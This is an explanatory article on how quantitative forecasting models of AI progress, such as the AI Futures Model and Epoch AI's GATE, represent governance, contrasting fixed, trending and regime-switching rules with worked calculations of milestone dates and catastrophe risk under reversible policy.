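# Reversible governance in quantitative models of AI futures

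## How models of AI futures represent governance

Quantitative models of AI futures are computer simulations that project how fast AI will improve, how much computing power developers will have and, in some cases, how likely a catastrophe is. These models increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026).

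Most of these models need an assumption about governance, meaning the laws, agreements and company commitments that restrain AI development. The simplest choice is to leave restraint out or hold it at one level throughout the simulation. Governance in a model is reversible if its strictness can both rise and fall within a single simulation. Actual policy can also tighten and loosen. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set AI safety directives, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a study of how rapid AI adoption could unsettle the economy, cites this episode as evidence that US policy has been volatile.

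### Inputs, equations and outputs

A modeller begins with inputs, such as the growth of compute (the chips and data centers that run AI) and the share of research work that AI can do. Equations of motion give the change in each quantity over a short time step, and the computer applies them repeatedly until the simulated period ends. One complete simulation is called a run.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), for example, installed compute doubles every six months. A developer divides it among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Capability, written F, then rises at the pace

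dF/dt = φ(F) × R^ε

Here R is the compute that goes into capability research, φ(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F, and ε measures how much additional compute helps. With ε at one half, quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research. Productivity φ(F) grows tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1, so more capable models speed up further research.

The points F = 0 and F = 1 are milestones from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a widely used forecasting model. F = 0 is the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates the coding work of a leading AI developer. F = 1 is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A milestone date is the simulated date at which AI first reaches a stated capability level, and the takeoff period is the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI.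 According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the takeoff period lasts 1.5 years at full speed, meaning that a lab allocates its compute as usual and faces no regulation. The 1.5-year estimate therefore assumes no governance restraint throughout the takeoff period.

A second common equation comes from the economics of innovation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses it for software progress:

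dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort. The larger β is, the harder further improvements become to find as quality rises, and the larger λ is, the more additional effort speeds up progress. Once AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to software quality, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. A rule that cut research effort by a constant fraction would lower the growth rate at every level of A but would not change λ or β, so an accelerating process would still accelerate, from a lower starting speed.

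The governance variable measures how strictly AI development is restrained at a given time. In the first equation it could be a ceiling on R, and in the second a fraction by which a rule reduces E. It can also act on deployment. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, binding evaluation requirements slow the spread of AI through the economy and so raise the rate of AI growth at which the economy's dynamics turn explosive, while deregulation lowers that rate. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters focus on conditional questions, such as how a timeline changes under a different diplomatic scenario. A model can be used to answer such questions only if it has a governance variable.

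### Random draws and feedback loops

Nobody knows the right values for most inputs to these models. The AI Futures Project states that only some of its parameter values rest on empirical data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". Modellers therefore specify a range of plausible values for each uncertain input. In a Monte Carlo model, the computer draws a random value from each range, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of outcomes. A forecaster can then report the median date of a milestone, or the share of runs in which some event occurs.

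*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, shows how much a model's results can depend on one input. The paper reports 10,000 runs of the AI Futures Model with parameters from August 2026. In 51% of them, better research judgement alone was enough to make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Replacing the model's assumption about how fast that judgement improves with the paper's own, faster estimate raised the share to 88%. The paper describes these results as "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". Sarma and colleagues report a similar sensitivity in an older family of models, which use the human brain to estimate the compute needed for human-level AI. In those models, modest changes in the assumed efficiency of the brain can move the projected date by decades.

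To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, modellers add an equation for the chance of one each month, which might rise with capability and fall with safety research. They then calculate the share of simulation runs in which a catastrophe happens. No one has observed a catastrophe of this kind, so modellers choose the numbers in the equation by judgement.

A system-dynamics model tracks how stocks, flows and feedback loops change together over time. Installed chips are a stock, and new chip deliveries are a flow into it. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes reinforcing loops, which amplify an initial change, from balancing loops, which push a system back toward an equilibrium. It counts regulatory feedback and periodic audits as balancing loops. AI that speeds up research on its own successors creates a reinforcing loop. In a balancing loop, an accident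 might raise public concern, which leads to stricter rules and fewer accidents, after which concern fades and the rules loosen again. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, adds that developers adapt to the rules, sometimes by moving risk to places where regulators see less of it. In his view, simulating a rule before adopting it is more useful for exposing such side effects than for prediction.

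A single model can use both approaches, because "Monte Carlo" describes how a modeller runs a model and "system dynamics" describes how its quantities affect one another. The AI Futures Model, for instance, combines a feedback loop in AI research with random draws. For governance, the choice of approach affects how a repeal can occur. With random draws, a repeal can happen without a modelled cause, at a rate the modeller has chosen. In a feedback model without random draws, a repeal needs a cause inside the model, such as fading concern.

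### Five treatments of governance

Modellers have at least five ways to write down the path of the governance variable.

A **fixed parameter** is a governance variable that the modeller sets or the computer draws at random once per run, and that then stays the same. Drawing it at random does not make it reversible. If half the runs have strict rules forever and the other half have loose rules forever, half of the simulated worlds are strict on every date, but no strict rule ever ends.

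A **steady trend** is a governance variable that moves in one direction along a preset path, such as a cap on training compute that tightens every year. The path may be steep or shallow, and it may level off, but a model that uses a rising trend cannot represent repeal.

A **regime-switching model** moves at random between a few policy states, each with its own rules for how the system changes over time. For example, a two-state model might cap research compute in the strict state and leave it uncapped in the loose one. The transition rate is the chance per unit of time of switching from one state to another. The repeal hazard is the transition rate from the strict state to the loose one, given that the strict policy is still in force.

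A **one-way repeal hazard** is the special case in which strict rules can end but cannot come back. Hamilton's survey of how economists model abrupt changes, *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (2016), describes a related statistical model, the change-point model, in which a process leaves each regime for the next and never returns. The one-way hazard suits an agreement that would be very hard to negotiate a second time. It is probably too pessimistic for ordinary legislation, since a later legislature can pass a new law.

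A **policy shock** is a sudden random change in governance strictness, which may fade or persist. If a shock of size J arrives at time s, strictness at a later time t could be

g(t) = g₀ + J × exp(−k(t − s))

where g₀ is the usual level and k is the speed of fading. With k = 0 the shock is permanent. A temporary halt to large training runs after an accident would be a positive shock that fades. Economists face a comparable choice when they describe recessions. On one view that Hamilton sets out, a recession is just a run of unusually bad shocks to an economy that works as it always does. On the other view, different forces take over for a while, and a separate regime is the better description. For AI rules the choice depends on whether a repeal merely shifts the level of restraint or also changes how the rest of the model behaves.

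### The two-state chain

Regime switching came into wide use through economic statistics. Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, let the average growth rate of US output jump between a positive and a negative value at random dates, and found that these switches were a recurrent feature of the business cycle. Song and Woźniak (2021), in *Markov Switching*, trace the method to Goldfeld and Quandt (1973) as well. Economists have since applied it to policy, for example to a central bank whose control alternates between officials who are strict about inflation and officials who tolerate more of it. These economists infer hidden regimes from past data, whereas a modeller of AI futures chooses the states and the rates of switching between them, then simulates forward.

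The simplest model of reversible governance has two states, strict rules and loose rules. Let a, the repeal rate, be the chance per year that strict rules are replaced by loose ones, and let b, the enactment rate, be the chance per year that loose rules are replaced by strict ones.

Over a very short time Δt, a strict rule survives with probability 1 − aΔt. Multiplying these probabilities together over many short steps gives the chance that the rule survives t years without interruption, which is exp(−at). The average length of a strict spell is the area under that curve, 1/a. In the same way, a loose spell lasts 1/b years on average. The long-run share of time under strict rules is the average strict spell divided by the average length of a strict and a loose spell together:

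(1/a) / (1/a + 1/b) = b/(a+b)

The starting state matters for a while. If rules are strict today, the chance that they are strict t years from now is

b/(a+b) + a/(a+b) × exp(−(a+b)t)

This expression starts at 1 and falls toward the long-run share. The influence of the starting state decays at rate a+b, so it fades faster when switching in either direction is more frequent.

This example uses a = b = 0.25 a year, rates chosen only for illustration and not based on AI policy data. At these rates, periods of strict rules last four years on average, and rules are strict half the time. The table also includes a one-way case with the same repeal rate and no re-enactment.

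| Quantity | Formula | a = 0.25, b = 0.25 | a = 0.25, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a strict spell | 1/a | 4 years | 4 years |
| Chance that a strict rule lasts four years unbroken | exp(−4a) | 37% | 37% |
| Chance that rules are strict four years from now, if strict today | formula above, with t = 4 | 57% | 37% |
| Long-run share of time under strict rules | b/(a+b) | 50% | 0% |

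In the two-way case, the gap between 37% and 57% consists of runs in which strict rules ended and came back within the four years. Comparing only the first and last dates would show no change in those runs, even though AI development was under loose rules for part of the time.

In the example, a repeal rate of 0.25 a year gives a 22% chance of repeal within a year, not 25%, because fewer rules remain to be repealed as the year goes on. A few long spells raise the average length of a strict spell to four years, but half end within 2.8 years. A strict rule in force at the start of a 1.5-year takeoff has a 69% chance of lasting to the end.

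All of these formulas depend on the Markov assumption, under which the chance of leaving a state depends only on which state the model is in now. In the two-state chain with constant rates, a strict rule that has already survived four years therefore has the same 37% chance of surviving four more as a rule adopted yesterday. This may not hold for AI rules. An older rule may have an agency, a budget and firms that have already paid to comply, which would make repeal less likely. Elections would also bunch repeals around certain dates.

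Hamilton shows how to let the rates depend on observed variables instead of staying constant, but he advises caution because the postwar data he discusses include only 11 U.S. recessions, too few to support a detailed account of what triggers them. He expects a simple chain with constant rates to give a reasonable approximation. The record of AI rules is shorter still, which favors starting with the simple chain and running it at several different rates.

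### Overhang and anticipation

In a model, AI development can be faster after a rule is repealed than it was before the rule. This happens because of overhang, which is compute or knowledge built up under restriction that speeds development once the restriction ends. With the compute growth in *Agreements Have a Clock*, compute doubles twice during a one-year ban on capability research if chip deliveries continue. When the ban ends, developers have four times as many chips to put into research. With the paper's ε of one half, they progress twice as fast as they did before the ban at the same level of capability. A limit on chip production would leave much less overhang than a limit on research alone.

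An anticipation effect is a change in behavior today caused by the chance that policy will change later. A developer that expects a ban to end soon may keep buying chips and preparing training runs, while one that expects it to last may move its staff to other work. Hamilton objects to models in which policy changes on a fixed date, because the people in them must either have seen the change coming for years or have been certain that nothing would ever change. A repeal rate lets a model treat repeal as possible but not certain, but it does not produce an anticipation effect by itself. If the simulated developers divide their compute by a preset formula, a higher repeal rate does not change their behavior before the repeal happens. To produce the effect, the modeller has to write a decision rule in which the developers' choices depend on the rate.

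## Two AI models in which rules, once imposed, stay in force

The AI Futures Model and GATE both simulate how AI takes over human work. The AI Futures Project built the AI Futures Model to forecast when AI will automate AI research and how fast capabilities will grow after that. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, built GATE to study how automation would change economic growth and investment. Both models can include rules that restrain AI development, but no rule ends partway through any of the policy runs their developers describe.

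### The AI Futures Model

The main feedback in the AI Futures Model runs from AI capability to research speed and back. Capability depends on effective compute, which is the compute that goes into training the leading model multiplied by the efficiency of its software, A. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the coding in AI research. Its research taste, or judgement about experiments, also improves. Research effort, E, is then

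E = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on coding labor, both human and AI, and on the compute available for experiments. Extra coding labor only partly makes up for scarce compute. Research effort raises software efficiency through the innovation equation introduced earlier, with λ equal to 1 and β in the same role. More efficient software increases effective compute, which feeds back into research. If experiment throughput and training compute stay constant, and each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of research taste, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m−β), so progress accelerates if m is larger than β. In December 2025, 38% of runs with parameter values from Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, met this condition.

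Forecasts for the Automated Coder moved earlier during 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. By August, the team's medians for the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. Later dates remain quite possible. One forecaster's run of the August model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030, which the forecaster lowered to 60% to allow for factors outside the model.

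For a time the forecasts relied heavily on how fast AI's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks it can complete, grows. METR, which evaluates AI systems, criticized this reliance. According to its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing a single parameter for whether this growth accelerates could move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters instead of 33. The August version of the AI Futures Model adds two other ways to set the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on the leading developer's revenue. All three methods give similar dates.

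The AI Futures Project's August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The project clarified this assumption that month, whereas its earlier materials had implied an allowance for government intervention, although some of its forecasters had assumed none. The team considers a full-speed forecast more informative than a guess about the likelihood of various slowdowns. The forecasts therefore fix the effect of governance at zero, and anyone who wants an expected date has to add a separate judgement about policy.

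### Testing the pacing rules

Since the August update, the model also simulates the training run of the leading AI system, and software improvements take effect only after a developer has trained an AI system with them. This slows the simulated takeoff somewhat and lets the team estimate the effect of rules that reduce the compute available for AI development.

The AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to help develop ways to pace AI development. The team proposed several rules for US developers and simulated two of them.

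One proposal requires a developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve external customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes. The regulator doesn't have to judge which research is really about safety, because a developer that used this compute for capability research would be giving the results to its competitors. The remaining 5% can go to capability research. The team assumed that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the simulated developer effectively has 10% for capability research. The rule starts when AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone.

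The other proposal is a lag, under which developers may use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In the simulations, the lag allows faster progress than the minimum shares at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. The faster AI improves, the further a nine-month-old model falls behind the newest one, so the lag has its largest effect in runs with a fast takeoff. The team sees the later slowdown as an advantage because it thinks slowing down is most valuable late in the takeoff, when the risks are higher and more capable AI can help with safety research. Most of the extra time from the minimum shares comes at fairly low capability levels.

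Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, consider a simpler rule that caps capability research at 15% of compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of rapid AI self-improvement, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to set up a more durable policy.

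The AI Futures Project gives a more general estimate in *Plan A* (2026), a list of open research questions it published after proposing a US-China agreement to slow AI. The project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The slowdown is smaller than the cut partly because research effort also depends on coding labor and research taste. Most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about how fast software is improving today. The minimum shares would cut research compute somewhat less. In an example breakdown from Larsen and Dean, a developer spends 64% of its compute on capability research, so a fall to 10% would be about a sixfold cut.

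The time these rules gain depends on how long they last. The AI Futures Project compared different start dates for the minimum shares, assuming that the rule would then stay in place "indefinitely". Yet in the same proposal the team writes that domestic regulation has "a fairly limited shelf-life". It estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted, and expects the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent.

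The table below, calculated by hand rather than by running the AI Futures Model, illustrates how much the difference matters. It assumes a takeoff that would last 1.5 years at full speed, the team's own example, and a tenfold cut in research compute from the first day. A rule that slows progress by a factor of k for D years delays the end of the takeoff by D × (1 − 1/k) years, as long as the rule ends before the takeoff does.

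| Slowdown from ten times less compute | Takeoff under a permanent rule | Takeoff if the rule ends after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 5.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 6 times | 9 years | 2.3 years |
| 8 times | 12 years | 2.4 years |

The choice of slowdown estimate changes the length of the takeoff by almost seven years under a permanent rule, but by about two months under a one-year rule. Better measurements of how compute affects research speed would therefore improve the forecast for a lasting rule much more than for a short one.

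The last column assumes that progress returns to its former speed when the rule ends. In the AI Futures Model it might not, because some effects of the rule would outlast it. The stock of chips grows along a preset path whether or not a rule is in force, so a developer would have more compute at repeal than when the rule began. Software efficiency would be lower than if the rule had never been imposed. New software would also take effect only after another training run, which would delay part of the speedup.

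The two rules would leave different kinds of overhang. Ending the minimum shares would release chips for research, while ending the lag would let developers immediately use their newest models for research, since those models would already exist. The team also warns that companies might generate training data during a complete pause to use later. The model would not capture this effect because it assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms.

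The AI Futures Model would show no anticipation effect, because its chip path is an input and it divides compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and automated coding.

### GATE and the investment response

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a useful comparison because it describes a model in which investment does respond to expectations. This model is an integrated assessment model, meaning it joins a technical process to the whole economy. Spending on chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. Automation raises output, and part of that output pays for more chips and research.

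An imagined social planner decides how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner seeks the highest total consumption over time, counting later consumption for less, and in the standard version foresees the whole future perfectly. Rapid building costs extra. For ordinary capital, adding an amount I to a stock K costs

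I + a × I²/(2K)

where a higher a makes haste more expensive. Chips carry a similar penalty. The planner therefore spreads construction over time and begins before the new capacity is needed.

Users can represent policy in several ways. They can cap the size of training runs, tax purchases of hardware, or tax and subsidize AI research through a parameter that Epoch AI calls the R&D wedge, ξ. Software efficiency S grows at the rate

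θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is now spending on software research and θ, φ and λ are constants. With a wedge of ξ, the planner counts that spending as only I/ξ, which multiplies the expected benefit by ξ^(−λ). To take an illustration with chosen numbers, let ξ = 2 and λ = 0.5. The expected benefit of a given budget falls by 29%. If the value of better software did not change, the planner would halve research spending, and software efficiency would grow 29% more slowly. Slower software progress then means less automation and less output to invest. Epoch AI describes the same direction of change, with lower research investment and lower paths for both hardware and software efficiency.

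In GATE, a cap on training runs limits automation directly, because the share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of the largest training run, C_T, until it reaches 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that AI starts with 10% of tasks and needs a training run 10,000 times larger to do all of them. A cap at one tenth of the size needed for full automation would stop automation at 10% + 90% × 3/4, or about 78%. Because the standard planner's objective includes only consumption, a binding cap always counts as a loss in GATE. Any benefit from lower risk would have to come from outside the model.

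Epoch AI mentions no end date for any of these policies, and one would be hard to add for the wedge. The planner solves the model once, with mistaken beliefs about the returns to research, and follows that plan even after the returns turn out higher than expected, so removing a tax halfway through would not lead the planner to revise it. If a cap had an end date, a planner with perfect foresight would know the date from the beginning and could build chips in advance to start a huge training run the day the cap ended. Hamilton's objection to policy changes on a fixed date applies here, because everyone in the economy would treat the repeal as certain.

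To simulate a surprise repeal, a modeller could solve GATE twice. The first solution would treat the cap as permanent. The second would start on the day of the repeal with the first solution's stocks of chips and other capital, its hardware and software efficiency, and the size of its largest training run. A planner who expected a permanent cap would have had less reason to buy chips, so the overhang could be smaller than in the AI Futures Model, where policy doesn't affect chip growth. Chips also wear out in GATE, so an unused stock would shrink over time.

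GATE has an optional feature that makes the planner uncertain about the path of automation. The planner assigns a probability to each of several possible paths, which are identical at first, and drops those that new evidence rules out. Only one path reaches full automation, and the others level off before that. Epoch AI finds that such uncertainty can lower or delay investment. A modeller could adapt the feature so that the planner was unsure when a cap would end. But because the feature reveals one true path over time, rules that can return after a repeal would need a new process that keeps switching them on and off.

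### Repeal in newer versions and other models

The developers' published lists of changes and plans do not include a repeal process. The April and August 2026 updates to the AI Futures Model cover new data, revised parameters, the additional forecasting methods and the simulated training run. Epoch AI's plans for GATE, as of 2025, include competing firms, limits on training data, research outside AI, and constraints such as electricity supply. Other groups may have added repeal to unpublished versions of these models.

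Some other recent work also assumes that the rules stay in force. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a regulator who limits both how much service customers lose and how long each capability milestone is delayed. Gan asks whether the compute for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research, and does not focus on whether the limits would last. At least one takeoff risk model from 2026, however, lets a pause end early.

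The AI Futures Project's policy advice now includes conditions for reversing a pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) calls for a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by talks with China on an international slowdown. Under this plan, if the talks fail and China seems determined to race to superintelligence, the United States would resume development as slowly as it can without losing its lead. A constant repeal hazard would represent the plan poorly because the end of the pause depends on what China does. The AI Futures Model simulates the leading developer, so testing the plan would require adding a Chinese competitor whose progress could end the pause.

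## One small model with governance fixed, rising or reversible

The AI Futures Model and GATE have too many interacting parts to show what a reversal of policy does by itself. A model with a single equation can show it, and a reader can check every result by hand. Let g be the governance variable, with g = 0 for loose rules and g = 1 for strict ones. Progress toward an AI milestone, in units per year, runs at

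speed = 1 − 0.75g

Progress is therefore 1 unit a year under loose rules and 0.25 under strict rules, and the milestone requires 8 units. All values here and in the examples below are round numbers chosen for illustration. The model leaves out overhang after repeal and any change in behavior by developers who anticipate a reversal.

### Milestone dates under three assumptions

Suppose first that governance is fixed within each run, with strict rules in half the runs and loose rules in the other half. The loose runs reach the milestone after 8 years and the strict runs after 8/0.25 = 32 years. The mean is 20 years and the standard deviation is 12 years, but no run reaches the milestone near year 20.

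Suppose instead that strictness follows a steady trend, rising in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 20 years. Speed in year t is then 1 − 0.0375t, and accumulated progress is

t − 0.01875t²

which reaches 8 after 9.8 years. Every run gives the same date. Strictness is still just under one half when the milestone arrives, so the strictest rules come too late to affect it. The direction of the trend matters a good deal, since strictness that fell from 1 to 0 over the same 20 years would put the milestone at 15.0 years.

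In the third case, governance switches between strict and loose at a rate of 0.25 a year in each direction, and is equally likely to start in either state. The date now varies from run to run because it depends on when the switches happen. The calculation becomes easy if progress, rather than time, is the independent variable.

A unit of progress takes 1 year under loose rules and 4 years under strict rules. The rate of enactment per unit of progress is therefore 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and the rate of repeal per unit of progress is 0.25 × 4 = 1. This is the two-state chain from the first section, with progress in place of years, a = 1 and b = 0.25. The long-run share of the distance covered under strict rules is

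0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2

Strict rules are in force for half the time but only a fifth of the distance, because four years cover 1 unit under strict rules and 4 units under loose ones.

The coin toss makes the chance of strict rules 0.5 at the start. After x units of progress it has fallen to

p(x) = 0.2 + 0.3 × exp(−1.25x)

Each unit takes one year plus three extra years if rules are strict. Adding up p(x) over the 8 units gives an average strict distance of 0.2 × 8 + 0.3/1.25 = 1.84 units, so the mean milestone date is

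8 + 3 × 1.84 = 13.5 years

(The sum leaves out a term in exp(−10), which is too small to matter.) The standard deviation needs the mean square of the strict distance, M:

E[M²] = 2 ∫∫ p(x) × [0.2 + 0.8 × exp(−1.25(y − x))] dy dx = 5.40

where x runs from 0 to 8 and y from x to 8. The bracket is the chance that rules are strict at y if they were strict at x. The variance of M is 5.40 − 1.84², or about 2.02, its standard deviation is 1.42, and the standard deviation of the date is three times that, about 4.3 years.

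Kulkarni, Nicola and Trivedi analyze the same model in *On Modeling the Performance and Reliability of Multi-Mode Computer Systems*, where it describes a "switching server" that alternates at random between two working speeds. They prove that a job finishes before a given time exactly when the work accumulated by that time exceeds the size of the job. Questions about when a run reaches a milestone can therefore always be restated as questions about how much progress it has made by a given date. After 20 years, for example, a run has made 5 units of progress plus 0.75 for every loose year, so it has missed the milestone only if fewer than 4 of those years were loose. This happens in about 8.5% of the switching runs and 50% of the fixed ones.

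### Why the two peaks and the slowest worlds vanish

A switching run takes the full 32 years only if it starts under strict rules and they are not repealed during the 8 units of progress, which has a chance of 0.5 × exp(−8), or about 1 in 6,000. A run takes the minimum of 8 years if it starts under loose rules and no strict rule arrives for 8 years, which has a chance of 0.5 × exp(−2), or 6.8%. The other 93% of runs make some progress under each kind of rule, and their dates have a single peak at about 11 years with a tail to the right. Under switching, a bad draw lasts four years on average before a different one replaces it, rather than lasting the whole run as it does under fixed governance.

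Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, find a similar contrast in a model of an intelligence explosion in which improvements arrive at random. They also count time in "ideas" and then convert it to months. In their simulations, 90% of explosions take between 9.7 and 31.9 months when the model's parameters are known, each idea doubles software quality, and only the arrival of ideas is random. When they instead draw the returns to research once per run from a wide range, 15% of the runs that eventually explode take more than five years and 7% take more than ten. The mean waiting time is then infinite, because a few runs have returns so close to the threshold that they take almost forever. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations of their theorems, not as forecasts. The governance parameter in the small model takes only two values, so it cannot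 produce an infinite mean, but the long delays have the same cause.

*Completion times of jobs on two-state service processes and their asymptotic behavior* (Baykal-Gürsoy, Figueroa-Candia and Duan, 2025) studies a server that switches between a normal and a slower speed. It shows that averaging the completion times at the two fixed speeds always overstates the mean if the lengths of the spells and the size of the job are exponentially distributed. With the speeds and rates used here, rules that are strict half the time, and a job of 8 units on average, the paper's formula gives 13.45 years, whereas averaging the two fixed answers gives 20. The 13.52 years derived above differs slightly because the job in the paper varies in size.

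The hump depends on the milestone being far away relative to the length of a policy spell. If the milestone needed only 1.5 units, about as long in years as the AI Futures Project's full-speed takeoff, policy would never change in 46% of runs. A third of all runs would finish in exactly 1.5 years and 11% in exactly 6. The mean would be 3.0 years, compared with 3.75 under fixed governance. Fixed governance is therefore a better approximation for a short takeoff than for a forecast that covers decades.

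The small model assumes that no progress is lost when the rules change, and this assumption matters even more. Baykal-Gürsoy and colleagues also study servers that must restart their job at every change of speed. Their formula for that case gives a mean of 53 years for a job of 8 units, because the job almost always needs 8 unbroken years of loose rules. No AI rule would destroy all earlier progress, but one that forced developers to abandon half-finished training runs would destroy a little of it, and frequent reversals would then slow progress.

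### Catastrophe risk within 20 years

The second output is the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years. Let the hazard, the chance of a catastrophe per year if none has happened yet, be 1% under strict rules, 5% under loose ones, and 0.05 − 0.04g in between. If H is the sum of the yearly hazards over 20 years, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H).

With fixed governance H is 0.2 in the strict runs and 1.0 in the loose runs, and the chance of a catastrophe is

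1 − ½ × [exp(−0.2) + exp(−1.0)] = 40.7%

A steady hazard of 3% gives H = 0.6 in every run and a chance of 1 − exp(−0.6) = 45.1%. The rising trend gives the same result because its hazard falls from 5% to 1%, averaging 3%. The falling trend also gives this result, even though it delays the milestone by more than five years.

For switching, write the hazard as 3% plus or minus 2 points, and let w = √(0.25² + 0.02²) = 0.2508. Averaged over all the paths that policy can take, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

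exp(−0.6) × exp(−5) × [cosh(20w) + (0.25/w) × sinh(20w)] = 0.557

so the chance of a catastrophe is 44.3%. Here cosh and sinh are the hyperbolic functions found on most calculators, and the 5 is the switching rate of 0.25 multiplied by 20 years.

| Output | Fixed, half the runs strict | Rising trend | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean milestone date | 20 years | 9.8 years | 13.5 years |
| Standard deviation of the date | 12 years | 0 | 4.3 years |
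| Runs without the milestone by year 20 | 50% | 0% | 8.5% |
| Average progress by year 20 | 12.5 units | 12.5 units | 12.5 units |
| Catastrophe within 20 years | 40.7% | 45.1% | 44.3% |

Average progress by year 20 is the same in all three columns because average strictness over the 20 years is one half in each, and every strict year reduces progress by 0.75 units, whenever it comes and whichever run it falls in.

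The other outputs differ because of convexity. A curve is convex if it bends upward, so the average of its values at two points is higher than its value halfway between them. The time to the milestone at a constant speed, 8/speed, is strongly convex over a fourfold range of speeds. The milestone would take 12.8 years at the average speed of 0.625, but the times at the two extreme speeds, 8 and 32 years, average 20 years, 56% more. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe, exp(−H), is also convex, but it bends only slightly between H = 0.2 and H = 1.0. It is 54.9% at the average H, and the average of its values at the two extremes is 59.3%, only 8% more. A model with fixed governance therefore greatly overstates the mean delay and slightly understates the risk, compared with a model that spreads the same average strictness evenly over every run.

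The fixed model gives a lower risk because strict runs stay strict and are more likely to survive. After 20 years, they make up 69% of the runs that have avoided a catastrophe, and the average hazard among these survivors has fallen from 3% to 2.2% a year. With switching, the survivors keep moving between the two states, and their average hazard settles at 2.9%. Research on how to value future rewards uses the same mathematics. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) shows that if a hazard is constant but unknown, the chance of survival is an average of exponentials, so it does not fall exponentially. *Why wait?* (2026) finds that drawing the hazard from a Gamma distribution, a common distribution for positive numbers, leads to a discount rate that declines with delay. The risk depends on the spread of the hazards as well as their mean. If each run drew one permanent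 hazard from an exponential distribution with a mean of 3%, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years would fall to 37.5%.

### From slow switching to fast switching

Fixed governance and a steady average are the two ends of a scale, and the speed of switching decides where a model falls between them. If both transition rates equal q, the mean milestone date is

12.8 + 0.18 × (1 − exp(−40q))/q

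As q approaches zero, a run almost never leaves its starting state and the formula approaches 20 years. As q becomes large, every run passes through so many short spells that it moves at the average speed, and the mean approaches 12.8 years. The same reasoning gives the other outputs in the table.

| Average length of a spell | Mean milestone date | Standard deviation | Catastrophe within 20 years |
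|---|---|---|---|
| Endless (fixed governance) | 20.0 years | 12.0 years | 40.7% |
| 100 years | 18.7 years | 11.2 years | 41.2% |
| 20 years | 15.9 years | 8.6 years | 42.6% |
| 4 years | 13.5 years | 4.3 years | 44.3% |
| 1 year | 13.0 years | 2.1 years | 44.9% |
| Close to zero | 12.8 years | 0 | 45.1% |

Biologists use a similar pair of limits for populations in changing environments. In *Impacts of Tempo and Mode of Environmental Fluctuations on Population Growth* (2024), when the environment switches slowly, the population's make-up is close to the one that suits the current environment most of the time. Similarly, a run with long policy spells behaves for years like a run with fixed rules.

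The range in the last column is narrow because the chosen hazards are low. If the hazard under loose rules were 20% a year instead of 5%, the chance of a catastrophe within 20 years would be 58% with fixed governance, 83% with four-year spells and 88% with the steady average. A longer horizon also widens the range, even at the original hazards. Over 100 years, the chance is 81% with fixed governance and about 95% with either switching or the steady average.

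Some published scenarios use much higher hazards. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites a worked example by the AI Futures Project with a 75% chance of catastrophe during an 18-month takeoff at full speed. A constant hazard would have to be 0.92 a year to produce that chance, about 18 times the loose hazard used here. In the same example, the chance falls to about 40% under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The paper describes these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. At such hazards, whether strict rules can end could greatly affect the risk estimate as well as the dates.

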